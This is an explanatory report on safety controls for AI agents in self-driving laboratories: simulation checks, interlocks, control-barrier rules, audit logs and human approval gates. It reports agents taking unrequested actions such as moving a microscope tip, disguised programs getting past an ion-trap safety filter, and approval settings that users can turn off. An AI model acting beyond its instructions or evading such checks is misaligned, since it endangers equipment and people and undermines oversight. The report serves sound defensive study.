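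| A | 3.0 bar | 0.4 bar | 4.2 bar | No |
| B | 3.2 bar | 0.2 bar | 3.8 bar | Yes |

Recipe A has the lower predicted pressure, but the software rejects it because the prediction is less certain. A well-known algorithm called SafeOpt works on this principle. It starts from settings already known to be safe and moves outward only where its cautious estimate stays within the limit. Each safe result reduces uncertainty about nearby settings, which allows the next small step.

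The guarantee depends on the danger changing gradually, and some dangers don't. In a thermal runaway, heat speeds up a reaction, which then produces more heat. Suppose the heat a mixture produces doubles with every 10 °C, while the cooling system removes only 20 more watts:

| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 10 W | 20 W | 10 W |
| 40 °C | 20 W | 40 W | 20 W |
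| 50 °C | 40 W | 60 W | 20 W |
| 60 °C | 80 W | 80 W | 0 W |
| 70 °C | 160 W | 100 W | −60 W |

In tests at 30, 40 and 50 °C, the agent saw the margin grow and then hold steady. At 60 °C the margin is gone, and slightly above that the mixture heats itself. The agent could learn this limit by crossing it, but doing so might destroy the equipment or hurt someone.

People therefore have to find some limits in other ways, such as by using published data or testing tiny samples inside strong containers. Even these small tests can mislead, because larger volumes lose heat less easily. A vessel that is twice as wide, deep and tall holds eight times as much heat-producing liquid but has only four times the surface to lose heat through, so a mixture that stays cool in a small well may overheat in a flask.

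Small risks also add up over a long campaign. If each run has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 runs is about 63%. For the risk over the whole campaign to stay below 1%, the risk per run has to be no more than about one in 100,000. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it usually needs many trials. Chen and colleagues say that learning purely by trial and error is rarely practical in a physical laboratory. They suggest using simulators, old records and cautious learning objectives.

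### Safety exams for language models

A planner that recognised every hazard would need fewer of these protections, so researchers have tested how much language models know about laboratory safety. The best-known test is LabSafety Bench, by Zhou and colleagues (2024) at the University of Notre Dame and IBM Research. It has 765 multiple-choice questions based on American workplace safety rules and 3,128 open-ended questions about 404 laboratory scenarios. For the open-ended questions, a model has to list the hazards in a scenario or predict the consequences of an unsafe action.

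None of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Commercial models tended to do better than open ones on the multiple-choice questions but about the same on the open-ended scenarios. The researchers worry that fluent answers give people an "illusion of understanding" and lead them to trust a model too much. But the models date from the period of GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

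Two newer benchmarks come closer to what an agent would see in a working laboratory. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) contains 164 tasks photographed by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. A model had to spot unsafe conditions, explain the risk and write a plan. The correct plan was to stop and alert someone if the hazard was moderate, and to refuse if it was severe.

| | Multiple choice | Overall safety score | Severity of serious hazards underestimated |
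|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o had identical multiple-choice scores but differed by almost ten points in safety. The models often overlooked glassware and other transparent objects, which is a serious weakness in a laboratory. Removing the explicit safety rules from the prompt made performance much worse.

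The safety score averages ten measures, including how closely a model's list of hazards matches the experts' list, so GPT-5.2's score of 53.7 doesn't mean that it would act safely 54% of the time. GPT-4o graded some of the answers and seems to have been lenient. It gave its own plans 78.4%, although only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 756 questions based on real laboratory records. A model might see a photograph of a flask, read what has happened so far, and have to decide what to do next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.8%, but the questions are hard for people too. On a subset of 100 questions, five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%.

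The gap between the best models and trained people is therefore small on LabOPBench and large on LABSHIELD. The results may differ because of the newer models, the subject matter or the scoring. LabOPBench covers laboratory judgement in general, so a model could do well on it and still be weak on safety. The three leading models' most common mistakes were misreading the evidence and choosing an action that conflicted with it. Either mistake could start a chain of events that leads to a leak.

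One reason laboratories need protections outside the model is the number of decisions it makes. A model that judged 99% of hazardous situations correctly would still misjudge about ten in every thousand. *Safe-SDL* cites LabSafety Bench as proof that these protections are needed, but old scores alone are weaker support because models improve.

A written test also can't show how an agent behaves with equipment. An agent may know that a movement is risky and still make it in the middle of a long task, or write a safe plan and then a program that doesn't follow it. The test also leaves out physical problems that an agent's earlier actions can cause, such as an instrument drifting, a part sticking or a liquid spilling.

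### An agent at a microscope

In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested agents that wrote Python programs to control a real atomic force microscope and analyse its images. The microscope maps a surface by moving a very sharp tip across it, and a careless movement can break the tip or scratch the sample.

The researchers set 100 tasks, 66 of which used the part of the system that runs the microscope. GPT-4o succeeded in 65% of its attempts and GPT-3.5 in about 33%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led earlier question-and-answer tests on materials science, but it did unexpectedly badly here and often handed work to the wrong part of the system. This is direct evidence that knowledge shown in written tests doesn't guarantee good laboratory work, though all the models are now old.

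Some agents also did things nobody had asked for. When the researchers told GPT-4o to change only the cantilever, it also moved the tip, which the researchers considered potentially risky. On another task, it was told to take an image and calculate the friction, but it performed extra actions too. Other models did similar things. The final result was sometimes correct, so a reward based only on the result would have counted those runs as successes.

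Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agents may have been acting from memory instead of following instructions. The observations fit that explanation but don't establish it, because an agent could also have misread the task or decided that the extra step would help. It is also unclear how common the behaviour was. For GPT-4o, the researchers report a figure of 15% for failures to follow instructions, but the error categories add up to 38.3%, while the stated total is 29%.

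The team responded by withholding the documentation for sensitive operations such as laser alignment and factory calibration, where a small coding error could seriously damage the microscope, and left those jobs to trained people. This makes a mistake less likely, but an agent might still issue a command without its documentation, so a laboratory also needs barriers that block the command itself. The researchers considered having a person review risky actions but decided that this would slow the system too much.

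### Few reports or few accidents?

A scratched sample is a minor loss, but laboratories are automating more kinds of chemistry. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that safety research has to keep up, because accidents could range from near misses to catastrophic failures. It compares self-driving laboratories with self-driving cars, which also started in controlled conditions and then had to cope with more complicated ones, and asks what the field should do to make safety central.

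The comparison with cars is useful but has limits. Cars drive the same roads many times, so their developers can collect a lot of experience under similar conditions, whereas a discovery laboratory exists to try things that nobody has tried. A car can also often reduce the danger by pulling over, but a reaction may continue after the robot stops. Cutting the power could make things worse if it also turns off the cooling.

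Distance driven is also a natural unit for measuring car accidents. Laboratories need a similar unit to calculate an accident rate, and *Safe-SDL* proposes counting incidents per hour of operation and sorting them by severity.

*Safe-SDL* lists four kinds of incident from laboratories that use automation: reactions that produced more heat than the equipment could handle, robot collisions, mix-ups of materials, and departures from a biological protocol that compromised containment. The list is useful for deciding what to guard against, but it gives no dates, places or numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how often these incidents happen.

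Published research also contains smaller events that could count as near misses. Qiu and colleagues' robot hit the wall of a tube, GPT-4o moved a microscope tip without being instructed to, and Ginkgo's robots ran a plate whose design called for more liquid than the wells were supposed to hold. These events appear as details in papers on other topics, so someone looking for accident reports could easily miss them.

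The accident rate can therefore be high even when few accidents are publicly reported. If 20 laboratories each had five incidents a year, and one incident in 50 became public, outsiders would see two reports for 100 incidents. A laboratory that reports 50 near misses also isn't necessarily more dangerous than one that reports none, because it may just be watching more closely.

Even a complete record without accidents is limited evidence of safety. If a laboratory has had no accidents in n similar, independent runs, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more autonomy after a period without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations. Three hundred runs without an accident rule out only a rate above about 1% per run, which is reassuring for experiments with food colouring but not for work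 that could injure someone. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 accident-free runs, and they would have to resemble the laboratory's future work.

Near misses can provide evidence sooner than accidents because they usually happen more frequently and often have the same causes. *Safe-SDL* recommends recording them without blame and sharing anonymised reports internationally, as aviation does. One laboratory might see a loose temperature probe once in several years, but twenty laboratories that pooled their reports could recognise the pattern before a loose probe injured anyone.

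## What checks stand between an agent's plan and the equipment?

Published designs for self-driving laboratories put several checks between the agent and the machines. Some examine a command before it runs, and others monitor what happens afterwards. For example, staff who learn of a loose temperature probe at another laboratory can fit a second probe in their own and compare the two readings.

Take a command to add 5 millilitres from bottle B to a vessel and warm the mixture to 70 °C. It might meet these checks:

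| Check | An error it catches | An error it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The command gives no unit for the volume | The agent meant 0.5 millilitres |
| Inventory | Bottle B holds only 3 millilitres | Someone refilled bottle B with a stronger solution |
| Compatibility | A rule forbids mixing these two substances | The mixture is dangerous, but nobody wrote a rule about it |
| Simulation | The vessel would overflow | The reaction gives off more heat than the model predicts |
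| Hardware interlock | The heater passes its maximum temperature | The mixture is heating itself |
| Monitoring | The temperature rises faster than expected | Vapour escapes where there is no gas sensor |
| Shutdown | The pump keeps running after an alarm | Liquid already in the vessel keeps reacting |

One wrong record can defeat several checks. The refilled bottle passes the first four because the format is correct and the next three rely on the inventory. Only sensors have a chance of revealing the problem during the run. Anyone adding a check should therefore ask whether it uses different evidence from the existing ones.

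### Checking the command

The simplest protection is to limit what the agent can ask for. In *PUDA* (2026), a system for connecting agents to laboratory equipment, the agent picks a named command and fills in its settings. People have reviewed the drivers (the programs that operate each device), and the agent can't rewrite them during an experiment. The software confirms that the protocol has the right structure and that the command exists, then sends the command only to the intended device. These checks would stop a misspelled command, but not a valid temperature that is too high for a particular solvent. *PUDA* leaves such limits to drivers, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human reviewers.

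*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes software that compares each request with the campaign's approved limits, verifies that the sample exists, reserves the instrument, and accepts only methods on an approved list. If a check fails, the agent receives an error message in a fixed format. The software also checks the instrument's status right after submission, which reveals a run that never started. But a record that a sample exists doesn't prove that the right tube is in the instrument.

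Laboratories usually write their safety rules for people. *LabGuard* (2026) turns such rules into programs that can block a robot. For example, if the robot's controller proposes a transfer that would combine hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, a program that forbids the mixture blocks the transfer before it starts.

Some rules concern the order of actions. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* describes a rule checker that Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues built for a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. They drew its rules from three months of recorded commands, existing programs and conversations with the laboratory's researchers. Each action has expected results and conditions that must be met beforehand. For example, a device's door must be open before a robot arm reaches inside. After each action,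 the tool reads the state of every device and raises an alarm if any state differs from the expected result.

To test the tool, a colleague put bugs into experiment programs on a cheaper copy of the laboratory. The tool caught every error involving the door of a dosing device, but it missed a collision between two robot arms. Each arm used its own coordinates, and converting them to a shared system gave an average error of 3 centimetres. The arms' built-in limits may not prevent such a collision either, because limits that stop an arm from hitting the floor do not necessarily account for a second arm. Wattoo and colleagues solved the problem by letting only one arm move at a time, or by keeping the arms on opposite sides of a virtual wall.

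The rule checks added about 0.03 seconds to each command, or 1.5%. Simulating the arm's path as well added about two seconds and more than doubled the running time, mostly because of the simulator's graphical display.

### VERID's simulation

Simulation can find errors that depend on the current state of the whole laboratory. VERID, the Google software that Delley and colleagues used for their dye experiments, keeps a digital twin that records the position, shape and contents of every item on the robot's deck, down to single wells and pipette tips. The twin also includes relationships between items, such as a lid covering a plate. An agent can query the twin for details such as the height of the liquid in one well.

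The agent writes its protocol in blocks, such as one series of dilutions. Before the robot runs a block, VERID copies the twin's current state and runs the block on the copy, skipping through waiting times. The simulator tracks liquids, tips, positions and time. It rejects a block that would draw from an empty well, overfill a full one, use more tips than remain, or pipette into a covered plate. The simulation is mandatory, and VERID repeats the check when the agent sends the block to the robot, in case something has changed.

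In one experiment, the agent planned to lower all eight channels of a pipetting head into a trough of dye. The simulator rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was only 71.2 millimetres long. The agent then mixed the dye with seven channels, which span 63.0 millimetres, and took its samples with four channels at a time. A format check would have passed the original plan, because the robot has eight channels.

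The twin also helps after an interruption. When communication failed while the robot was working on the last of four dyes, VERID still had a record of the finished steps, so the agent resumed from that point. Without such a record, restarting a protocol could add an ingredient twice.

VERID's simulator tracks volumes and positions, but it doesn't model how liquids settle or cling to plastic, so it missed both pipetting faults in the dye experiments. Repeating the runs would only have reproduced the same faults.

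In the serial dilution, dense dye had settled where the tips were working, so each transfer carried forward 68% to 70% of the dye instead of 50%. At a dilution factor of 1.45 per step, eleven steps dilute a dye only about 60 times, instead of the 2,048 times expected from halving. The agent changed the protocol to raise the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mix each well by drawing liquid from near the bottom and releasing it near the top. The average dilution factor per step then rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

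Each channel was supposed to deliver 12 microlitres of dye, but dye carried over as a film inside seven of the tips added another 4.9 microlitres, or about 41%. The accurate eighth channel therefore looked about 29% too weak compared with the others (1 ÷ 1.41 is 0.71), and someone who adjusted it to match them would have miscalibrated the only channel that was working properly.

VERID made both faults easier to diagnose by storing video, snapshots of the twin, and a line-by-line command log on one timeline. The case studies show that the simulation can catch real mistakes, but not what share of mistakes it catches. The experiments used only water and food colouring, so they didn't test the rules in VERID's design against hazardous chemical combinations.

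### Safe-SDL's rule for approaching a limit

A fixed limit can trigger too late. If the limit is 80 °C, a mixture at 79 °C that is heating at 10 °C per minute is still within the limit but will cross it in six seconds. *Safe-SDL* therefore proposes controlling how fast a laboratory approaches a limit, as well as setting the limit itself.

The first step is to write down the operating limits for everything that affects safety, such as temperature, pressure, the position of a robot arm and the order of steps. *Safe-SDL* uses x for the laboratory's state and h(x) for the margin remaining before a limit. The safe set is every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. If there are several limits, every margin must be zero or more.

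The second step is a control-barrier condition, which lets the margin shrink only in proportion to its size:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is how fast the margin changes, and γ is a rate that people choose. Suppose the only concern is a temperature limit of 80 °C. Then x is the temperature, h = 80 − x, and with γ set to 0.5 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 0.5 × (80 − x) degrees per minute:

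| Temperature | Margin | Fastest permitted rise |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C per minute |
| 70 °C | 10 °C | 5 °C per minute |
| 78 °C | 2 °C | 1 °C per minute |
| 80 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C per minute |

At 70 °C, the controller caps heating at 5 °C per minute. It reduces a command of 8 °C per minute to 5 and leaves a command of 4 unchanged. *Safe-SDL* describes this as making the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. A mixture always heated at the fastest permitted rate goes from 70 °C to 73.9 °C in one minute and 79.2 °C in five, and never quite reaches 80 °C.

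The rule works only if the equipment is strong enough. Suppose the mixture is at 78 °C and the reaction heats it by 6 °C per minute. The rule permits a rise of 1 °C per minute, so the controller needs 5 °C per minute of cooling. If only 3 °C per minute is available, the temperature rises by 3 °C per minute, the guarantee fails, and the mixture reaches the 80 °C limit in 40 seconds. Even 5 °C per minute of cooling would soon be too little, because holding the mixture at 80 °C takes 6. Before the run, people have to establish that the cooling system can remove heat as fast as the reaction could produce it.

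The controller also has to measure often enough. If it read the thermometer only every three minutes, it could measure 70 °C, allow heating at 5 °C per minute until the next reading, and let the mixture reach 85 °C. A smaller γ would make the controller slow the heating earlier, but the experiment would take longer.

### Treating each action as a transaction

Agents also give separate instructions, such as adding a catalyst or moving a plate. For these, *Safe-SDL* borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. It calls the procedure CRUTD, after the first five of these steps:

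1. **Create:** the agent requests a change, and the software logs the request with the reasoning behind it.
2. **Read:** the software reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Undergo:** the digital twin simulates the whole change, including what happens on the way to the final state.
4. **Test:** the software compares the simulation with the operating limits.
5. **Do:** the equipment carries out the action while sensors watch for departures from the prediction.
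6. **Confirm:** the software verifies that the laboratory reached the intended state, then releases the equipment.

In the catalyst example, the third step predicted the spike to 300 °C and the fourth rejected the command. Reserving the equipment also prevents two agents from sending it conflicting instructions.

The comparison with databases no longer holds when a step fails halfway. A bank can cancel a failed transfer and restore both balances. *Safe-SDL* likewise calls for "rollback" where appropriate, but restoring an old inventory file doesn't separate two liquids that have already mixed. It could even be dangerous, because the file would list a vessel as empty when it contains a partly completed reaction. After a failed step, the software needs to record what is in the vessel now.

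The paper offers a clear design but little evidence of how well the whole system works. The researchers leave their own deployment results to future versions.

### Interlocks, monitoring and emergency stops

Interlocks shouldn't depend on the planning software, because they matter most when that software is wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to operate laboratory devices. Each device's driver lists what the agent can measure and adjust, and which safety limits the system enforces. QuEra, a quantum computing company that tested the standard, says agents inherit the limits, interlocks and emergency stops that each device declares.

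A team at Carnegie Mellon University tested the standard by creating six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and an active emergency stop. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* (elmerdata.ai) reports that the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but the team tested only six faults and chose them itself. Anthropic plans to develop more safety evaluations with its partners before releasing the standard openly.

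Some protections need no software. *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves and rupture disks for pressure vessels. The valves open and the disks burst at a set pressure, even if the control system has failed completely. They protect the vessel only if an engineer has sized them for the highest pressure that could plausibly occur.

Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing, because the last reading from a robot that has stopped responding may look normal. Each time someone reads a robot's status, *La Agente Óptima* tests whether the robot is still responding. A separate program runs the same test in the background, in case nobody is checking the status.

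An emergency stop halts the equipment but may not leave it safe. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a page from the manual for a plate-handling robot, explains that the red button breaks the safety circuit and disables the motors. Agilent tells people to stay clear until the robot stops moving, and its recovery instructions begin with any plates or tubes the robot dropped. Wattoo and colleagues halt the experiment as soon as a command breaks a rule, but they warn that this could leave an arm holding a volatile substance where someone might bump into it.

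The right response therefore depends on the step. For a hot reaction, it may be to turn off the heater and pump but keep the cooling and stirrer running. Someone has to work this out before the experiment starts.

### Limits around model-written code

An agent's plans are easier to check when it chooses from a fixed list of commands than when it writes its own programs. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write its own programs for an ion trap, a machine that holds charged atoms in place with electric fields so researchers can control them with lasers. The agent built a full set of calibration routines, while people supplied goals, equipment details and occasional advice.

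A filter between the agent and the machine protects the equipment from settings outside its limits, such as too much radio-frequency power. The filter first screens each program for forbidden kinds of operation. It then runs the program in a simulator on a separate computer, lists every hardware operation the program would perform, and compares each one with limits an operator has set for that device. If everything passes, the filter issues an authorisation that works once and only for that exact program. If the program uses a device without listed limits, or the simulation is inconclusive, the filter blocks the program and refers it to a person.

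Wang and colleagues kept the most hazardous equipment away from the agent. The filter always refuses commands to a valve that admits oxygen, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms. No language model takes part in the automatic decisions, so persuasive wording can't change them.

The researchers tested the filter on a second ion-trap system in Maryland. They used the live control hardware but no trapped ions, so the tests covered commands but not experimental results. They submitted 1,932 programs, many designed to get past the filter, and ran about 250 further tests of its internal parts. The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration programs, so its false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.5% if future programs resemble those. The filter also rejected every direct command that exceeded a listed limit.

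Some deliberately disguised programs got past the filter. Wang and colleagues designed it for an agent that makes mistakes, not one that tries to evade it, and they plan to replace the list of forbidden operations with a list of permitted ones. *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary by the University of Maryland's quantum laboratory, QLab, reports that "every unsafe or disallowed request is correctly blocked", but that is true only of the requests the filter was designed to check.

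Even with an honest agent, the filter has several blind spots:

- **Wrong or missing limits.** Several laser channels may each be within their own limits but deliver too much power together. The filter catches this only if an operator has set a combined limit.
- **Old approvals.** The filter remembers programs it has already approved. When operators tighten a limit, they have to clear the affected approvals themselves.
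- **Choices made during a run.** A program may do one thing if a detector sees light and another if it doesn't. The simulator always assumes a reading of zero, so it follows only one path. Twenty such choices would create more than a million paths. The filter therefore tries to reject programs of this kind.
- **Pointless experiments.** A program can respect every limit and still measure nothing useful.

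The filter provides a narrow guarantee that people can test, which seems more useful than a vague assurance that an agent is safe. But it covers only the ion trap's equipment. A chemistry laboratory would also need a simulator to predict what happens inside the flask, which is much harder than listing voltages.

### Records for finding out what went wrong

When a fault gets through, investigators need to know which part of the system failed. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a record that links each action to the events that led to it. The record includes the agent's proposal, the safety decision and its reason, the exact command sent, the device's reply, and any human override. Sensor readings are stored with their units, time and calibration version. An investigator could then tell a bad proposal from a faulty pump. The agent's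 transcript alone wouldn't be enough because, as elmerdata.ai points out, it isn't evidence of what the instruments physically did.

The proposal distinguishes a command that a device has accepted from one that it has completed. This matters if, for example, a pump adds 5 millilitres but its confirmation never arrives. If the software tries again, the vessel receives 10. Zhang and colleagues would give each command a unique label so that the system can recognise a duplicate. They would also mark steps with irreversible effects so that the software can require stronger approval or forbid automatic retries.

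Safety monitoring would continue during long waits, such as when a reaction cools overnight. The monitor would convert the remaining margins for temperature, contact force and distance to a common scale and act on the smallest. For example, if the scaled margins are 0.6 for temperature and 0.2 for distance, the overall margin is 0.2. The monitor would therefore respond to a robot arm that is too close to a flask even when the temperature is well within its limit. The system would also stop if readings became invalid or out of date.

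Much of this is still a plan. The control software, device connections and basic logging exist, but Zhang and colleagues write that they have yet to train the model that would choose the actions, test the system with deliberate faults, move it between different devices, or collect safety statistics. In normal use, the current log only accepts new entries, but someone with enough access to the computer could still change it. Better protection would need stricter access controls and storage that reveals tampering.

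To fill the gap in safety testing, they propose measuring how often the system breaks a limit, what share of dangerous actions it stops, how many normal actions it blocks by mistake, and how long it takes to reach a safe state after a failure. They add that a record without accidents means little unless the system has faced realistic faults.

### Faults that can pass every check

A harmful action can look reasonable if an agent misunderstands the physical situation. When researchers at Genentech used Claude to run a protein test through Anthropic's hardware standard, bubbles in a thick protein solution caused an error. According to elmerdata.ai, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Anthropic reports that researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the problem was physical and not a software bug. Limits on the equipment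 wouldn't have helped, because a pipette can foam a sample while operating within its permitted range.

**Failed sensors** can make a correct safety rule unsafe. If a slipped probe read 63 °C when the mixture was at 78 °C, the controller with the 80 °C limit would allow a rise of 8.5 °C per minute instead of 1. A test for missing or outdated readings wouldn't detect the error, because the probe would still be sending current, plausible readings.

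**Unlisted hazards** are a particular problem in a laboratory that makes new materials, because nobody can write a rule about a reaction that hasn't been seen before. *Safe-SDL* suggests making cautious assumptions about heat until experiments provide better data, and designing processes to stay within material limits even if the cooling fails completely. If a small batch starts at 40 °C and contains only enough energy to warm itself by 30 °C, it can't pass 70 °C. This protection works even if every sensor and program fails, but someone still has to estimate how much energy the batch contains.

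Steps that can't be undone leave the least room for error, because a check has to catch any problem before the step is complete. Adding an ingredient in small portions helps. If a robot adds 5 millilitres in ten equal portions and stops when the temperature jumps after the second, 4 millilitres are still in the bottle. But a reaction that starts slowly may show no change until all ten portions are in the vessel.

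## When should a person have to approve, and how much does approval catch?

An approval gate is a point at which work waits until an authorised person agrees to continue. For example, a robot that adds an ingredient in ten portions could stop for approval after each one. Gates slow the work, and the person may approve a mistake, so a laboratory has to choose carefully where to put them.

### Six things to approve

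Suppose an agent is looking for a cheaper way to make a compound, and its method involves adding a reactive ingredient to a warm mixture. A person could approve its work at six points:

| Approval of | What the reviewer needs to see | An error the reviewer could catch | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The reward formula and what it leaves out | The formula ignores hazardous waste | Nothing starts |
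| The campaign | Materials, permitted ranges and number of runs | The temperature range goes too high | Nothing starts |
| The plan | Every step, the calculated amounts and the simulated result | One amount is 100 times too small | Nothing starts |
| A hazardous step | Current readings and what the vessel contains | The mixture is already too warm | The robot doesn't add the ingredient |
| A change beyond the operating limits | The old and new limits, and the evidence for changing them | The only reason for the change is a higher score | The old limits stay in force |
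| A restart after a fault | The cause, the finished steps and the contents of each vessel | The pump has already added the ingredient | The equipment stays in a safe state |

Approving a goal takes little time, but the person learns little about what will happen. Someone who agrees to "lower the cost" may not know that the agent will propose heating the mixture to 70 °C. A person who approves each hazardous step just before it happens is much better informed, but a long campaign may contain hundreds of such steps. Neither kind of approval would reliably catch a refilled bottle with an outdated label, because the reviewer would see the same wrong record as the software.

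Approval should also apply to one exact version of the plan, so that the agent can't revise a program after someone has approved it. For this reason, the software in Self-Building Labs rejects any altered file.

The laboratory also has to decide who may approve what, which can be difficult at a large facility. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a single control system with a few million channels at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. The system has no natural boundaries between instruments for dividing up approval rules.

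### When nobody answers

Waiting for approval is usually harmless before an experiment starts. Once a reaction is under way, it continues even if the software pauses. Suppose a mixture is 20 °C below its temperature limit and warming by 2 °C per minute, so it will reach the limit in ten minutes. If the person on call takes five minutes to notice the message, five to log in and five to understand the problem, the answer will come five minutes too late.

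The equipment therefore has to respond by itself, using a shutdown procedure that people approved beforehand. A missing reply should never count as permission to continue. It also helps to ask for approval before adding the reactive ingredient, when waiting is safer. Even then, the laboratory needs a maximum waiting time, because some warm mixtures break down or dry out.

A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, already relies on people to handle problems remotely. According to Scientific American, the robots stop when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student, who may be asleep, gets an email and a Slack message and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

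A laboratory should stop before it asks for help. But a camera shows a jammed rack more clearly than it shows what has spilled or whether a powder is the right one, so some restarts should wait until someone can look in person. The article shows that people supervise laboratories this way, but it gives no response times or count of missed messages, so readers can't judge from it how well this supervision works.

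### Osprey's plans

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software for agents that operate large scientific facilities. The software writes a complete plan before it acts, showing what each step needs from earlier steps. A person can approve, edit or reject individual steps, and the software saves its state while it waits so that it can continue from the same point. Many agents instead choose each action after seeing the result of the last, which gives a person few natural points to intervene.

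The researchers tested Osprey at the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in Berkeley whose control system has more than 10,000 channels. In one test, the user asked how the gap between sets of magnets affected the size of the electron beam. The agent searched three days of records to find the range of gaps, then wrote a program that moved the magnets through 30 positions and back, taking five readings at each. An expert would normally need several hours to prepare and run this by hand.

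The agent couldn't write that program until it had found the range, so someone who approved only the plan would not have seen the exact movements. Osprey can therefore pause a second time and show the person the code before it runs. At the Advanced Light Source, every step that controls the machine requires human approval.

*Safe-SDL* describes Osprey as requiring approval before any hardware moves, but whether it does depends on how a facility sets it up. Hellert and colleagues describe approval as optional in the general framework, and a user can change the setting with a short typed command while the system is running. A facility that relies on approval should therefore control who can turn it off.

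Several accelerators now use Osprey, which also passes its commands through automatic filters, limit checks and authorisation. Its use there is good evidence that plan approval is practical at a working facility. But Hellert and colleagues don't report how many plans operators rejected or how many flawed ones they approved, so we can't tell from the deployment how much approval catches.

### What an expert missed in AutoLabs

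*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025), a study at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives more direct evidence. The researchers built a system that turns a chemist's request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals. They tested it on five experiments: preparing calibration samples, preparing electrolyte solutions, a synthesis on one plate, a synthesis across two plates, and a timed synthesis across two plates.

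The researchers compared 20 configurations, running each ten times. The configurations differed in whether they used one agent or several, and in whether they used a reasoning model, had calculation tools and checked their own work. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old.

One measure, F1, compared the agent's steps with a correct procedure written by people. It combines the share of the agent's steps that were correct with the share of required steps it included. If the correct procedure has 20 steps and the agent writes 20, of which 18 match, F1 is 0.90. The other measure was the typical error in chemical amounts, divided by the range of correct amounts. If those amounts run from 0 to 1,000 microlitres, a value of 0.03 means a typical error of about 30 microlitres.

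One configuration did best on steps, with an average F1 of about 0.87, and another did best on amounts, with an error of about 0.03. Both used the reasoning model throughout and checked their output against a list of common mistakes. Some errors only split one addition of water into several, so the F1 score doesn't mean that 13% of steps were dangerous.

Other errors were more serious. In the electrolyte experiment, models without reasoning treated a 1% solution of an ingredient as if it were pure. Reaching a concentration of 0.4% in 500 microlitres takes 200 microlitres of that solution, but a model making this mistake would call for 2. A reviewer could easily accept "add 2 microlitres" as reasonable, but would be more likely to notice the error if shown the calculated final concentration of 0.004%.

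The team then had three data scientists and software engineers answer AutoLabs' questions, with instructions not to volunteer corrections. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting procedures were less accurate than when an automatic reply told AutoLabs to use its best judgement. This shows that involving a person can make a plan worse if that person doesn't know the answers. It doesn't measure how many errors non-experts would catch as reviewers, because the participants weren't supposed to look for any.

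Accuracy improved on most of the experiments when a systems engineer who knew the robot well was told to correct any mistakes. The engineer noticed, for example, that AutoLabs had left density out of a calculation. AutoLabs had flagged the omission in its output, but the engineer thought a non-expert might overlook the warning.

Even so, the expert missed several errors. AutoLabs left out stirring commands in one experiment and assigned caps and stirring rates to the wrong plates in another. In the timed experiment, it set a stirring rate to zero and added an unnecessary delay. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to miss when someone is concentrating on the main chemical additions.

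In the journal version of the AutoLabs paper, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) call for a human expert to verify experiments before execution because the system relies only on written instructions to the model to enforce many of the robot's limits. They acknowledge that the model may not follow these instructions, especially in long conversations or unfamiliar cases. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, reports that the physical robot fully executed only two of the five experiments.

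The researchers sensibly propose that experts judge the overall design and software check details such as whether every plate has a stirring rate. But the evidence comes from one expert and one robot. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the study doesn't show whether those mistakes would be easier or harder to spot.

### How much can one person review?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, might explain some of what the AutoLabs expert missed. The study can't show this, because the expert didn't also write the same procedures without AutoLabs. Ordinary mistakes are another possible explanation.

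The number of decisions is a clearer problem. PNNL (2026) estimates that automation lets researchers run five to ten times as many experiments as they could by hand, which means more plans to approve. Reviewing each of the 28,008 recipes in the GPT-5 protein study for two minutes would have taken about 934 hours, or 23 working weeks. A reviewer with that workload would probably start approving recipes without reading them.

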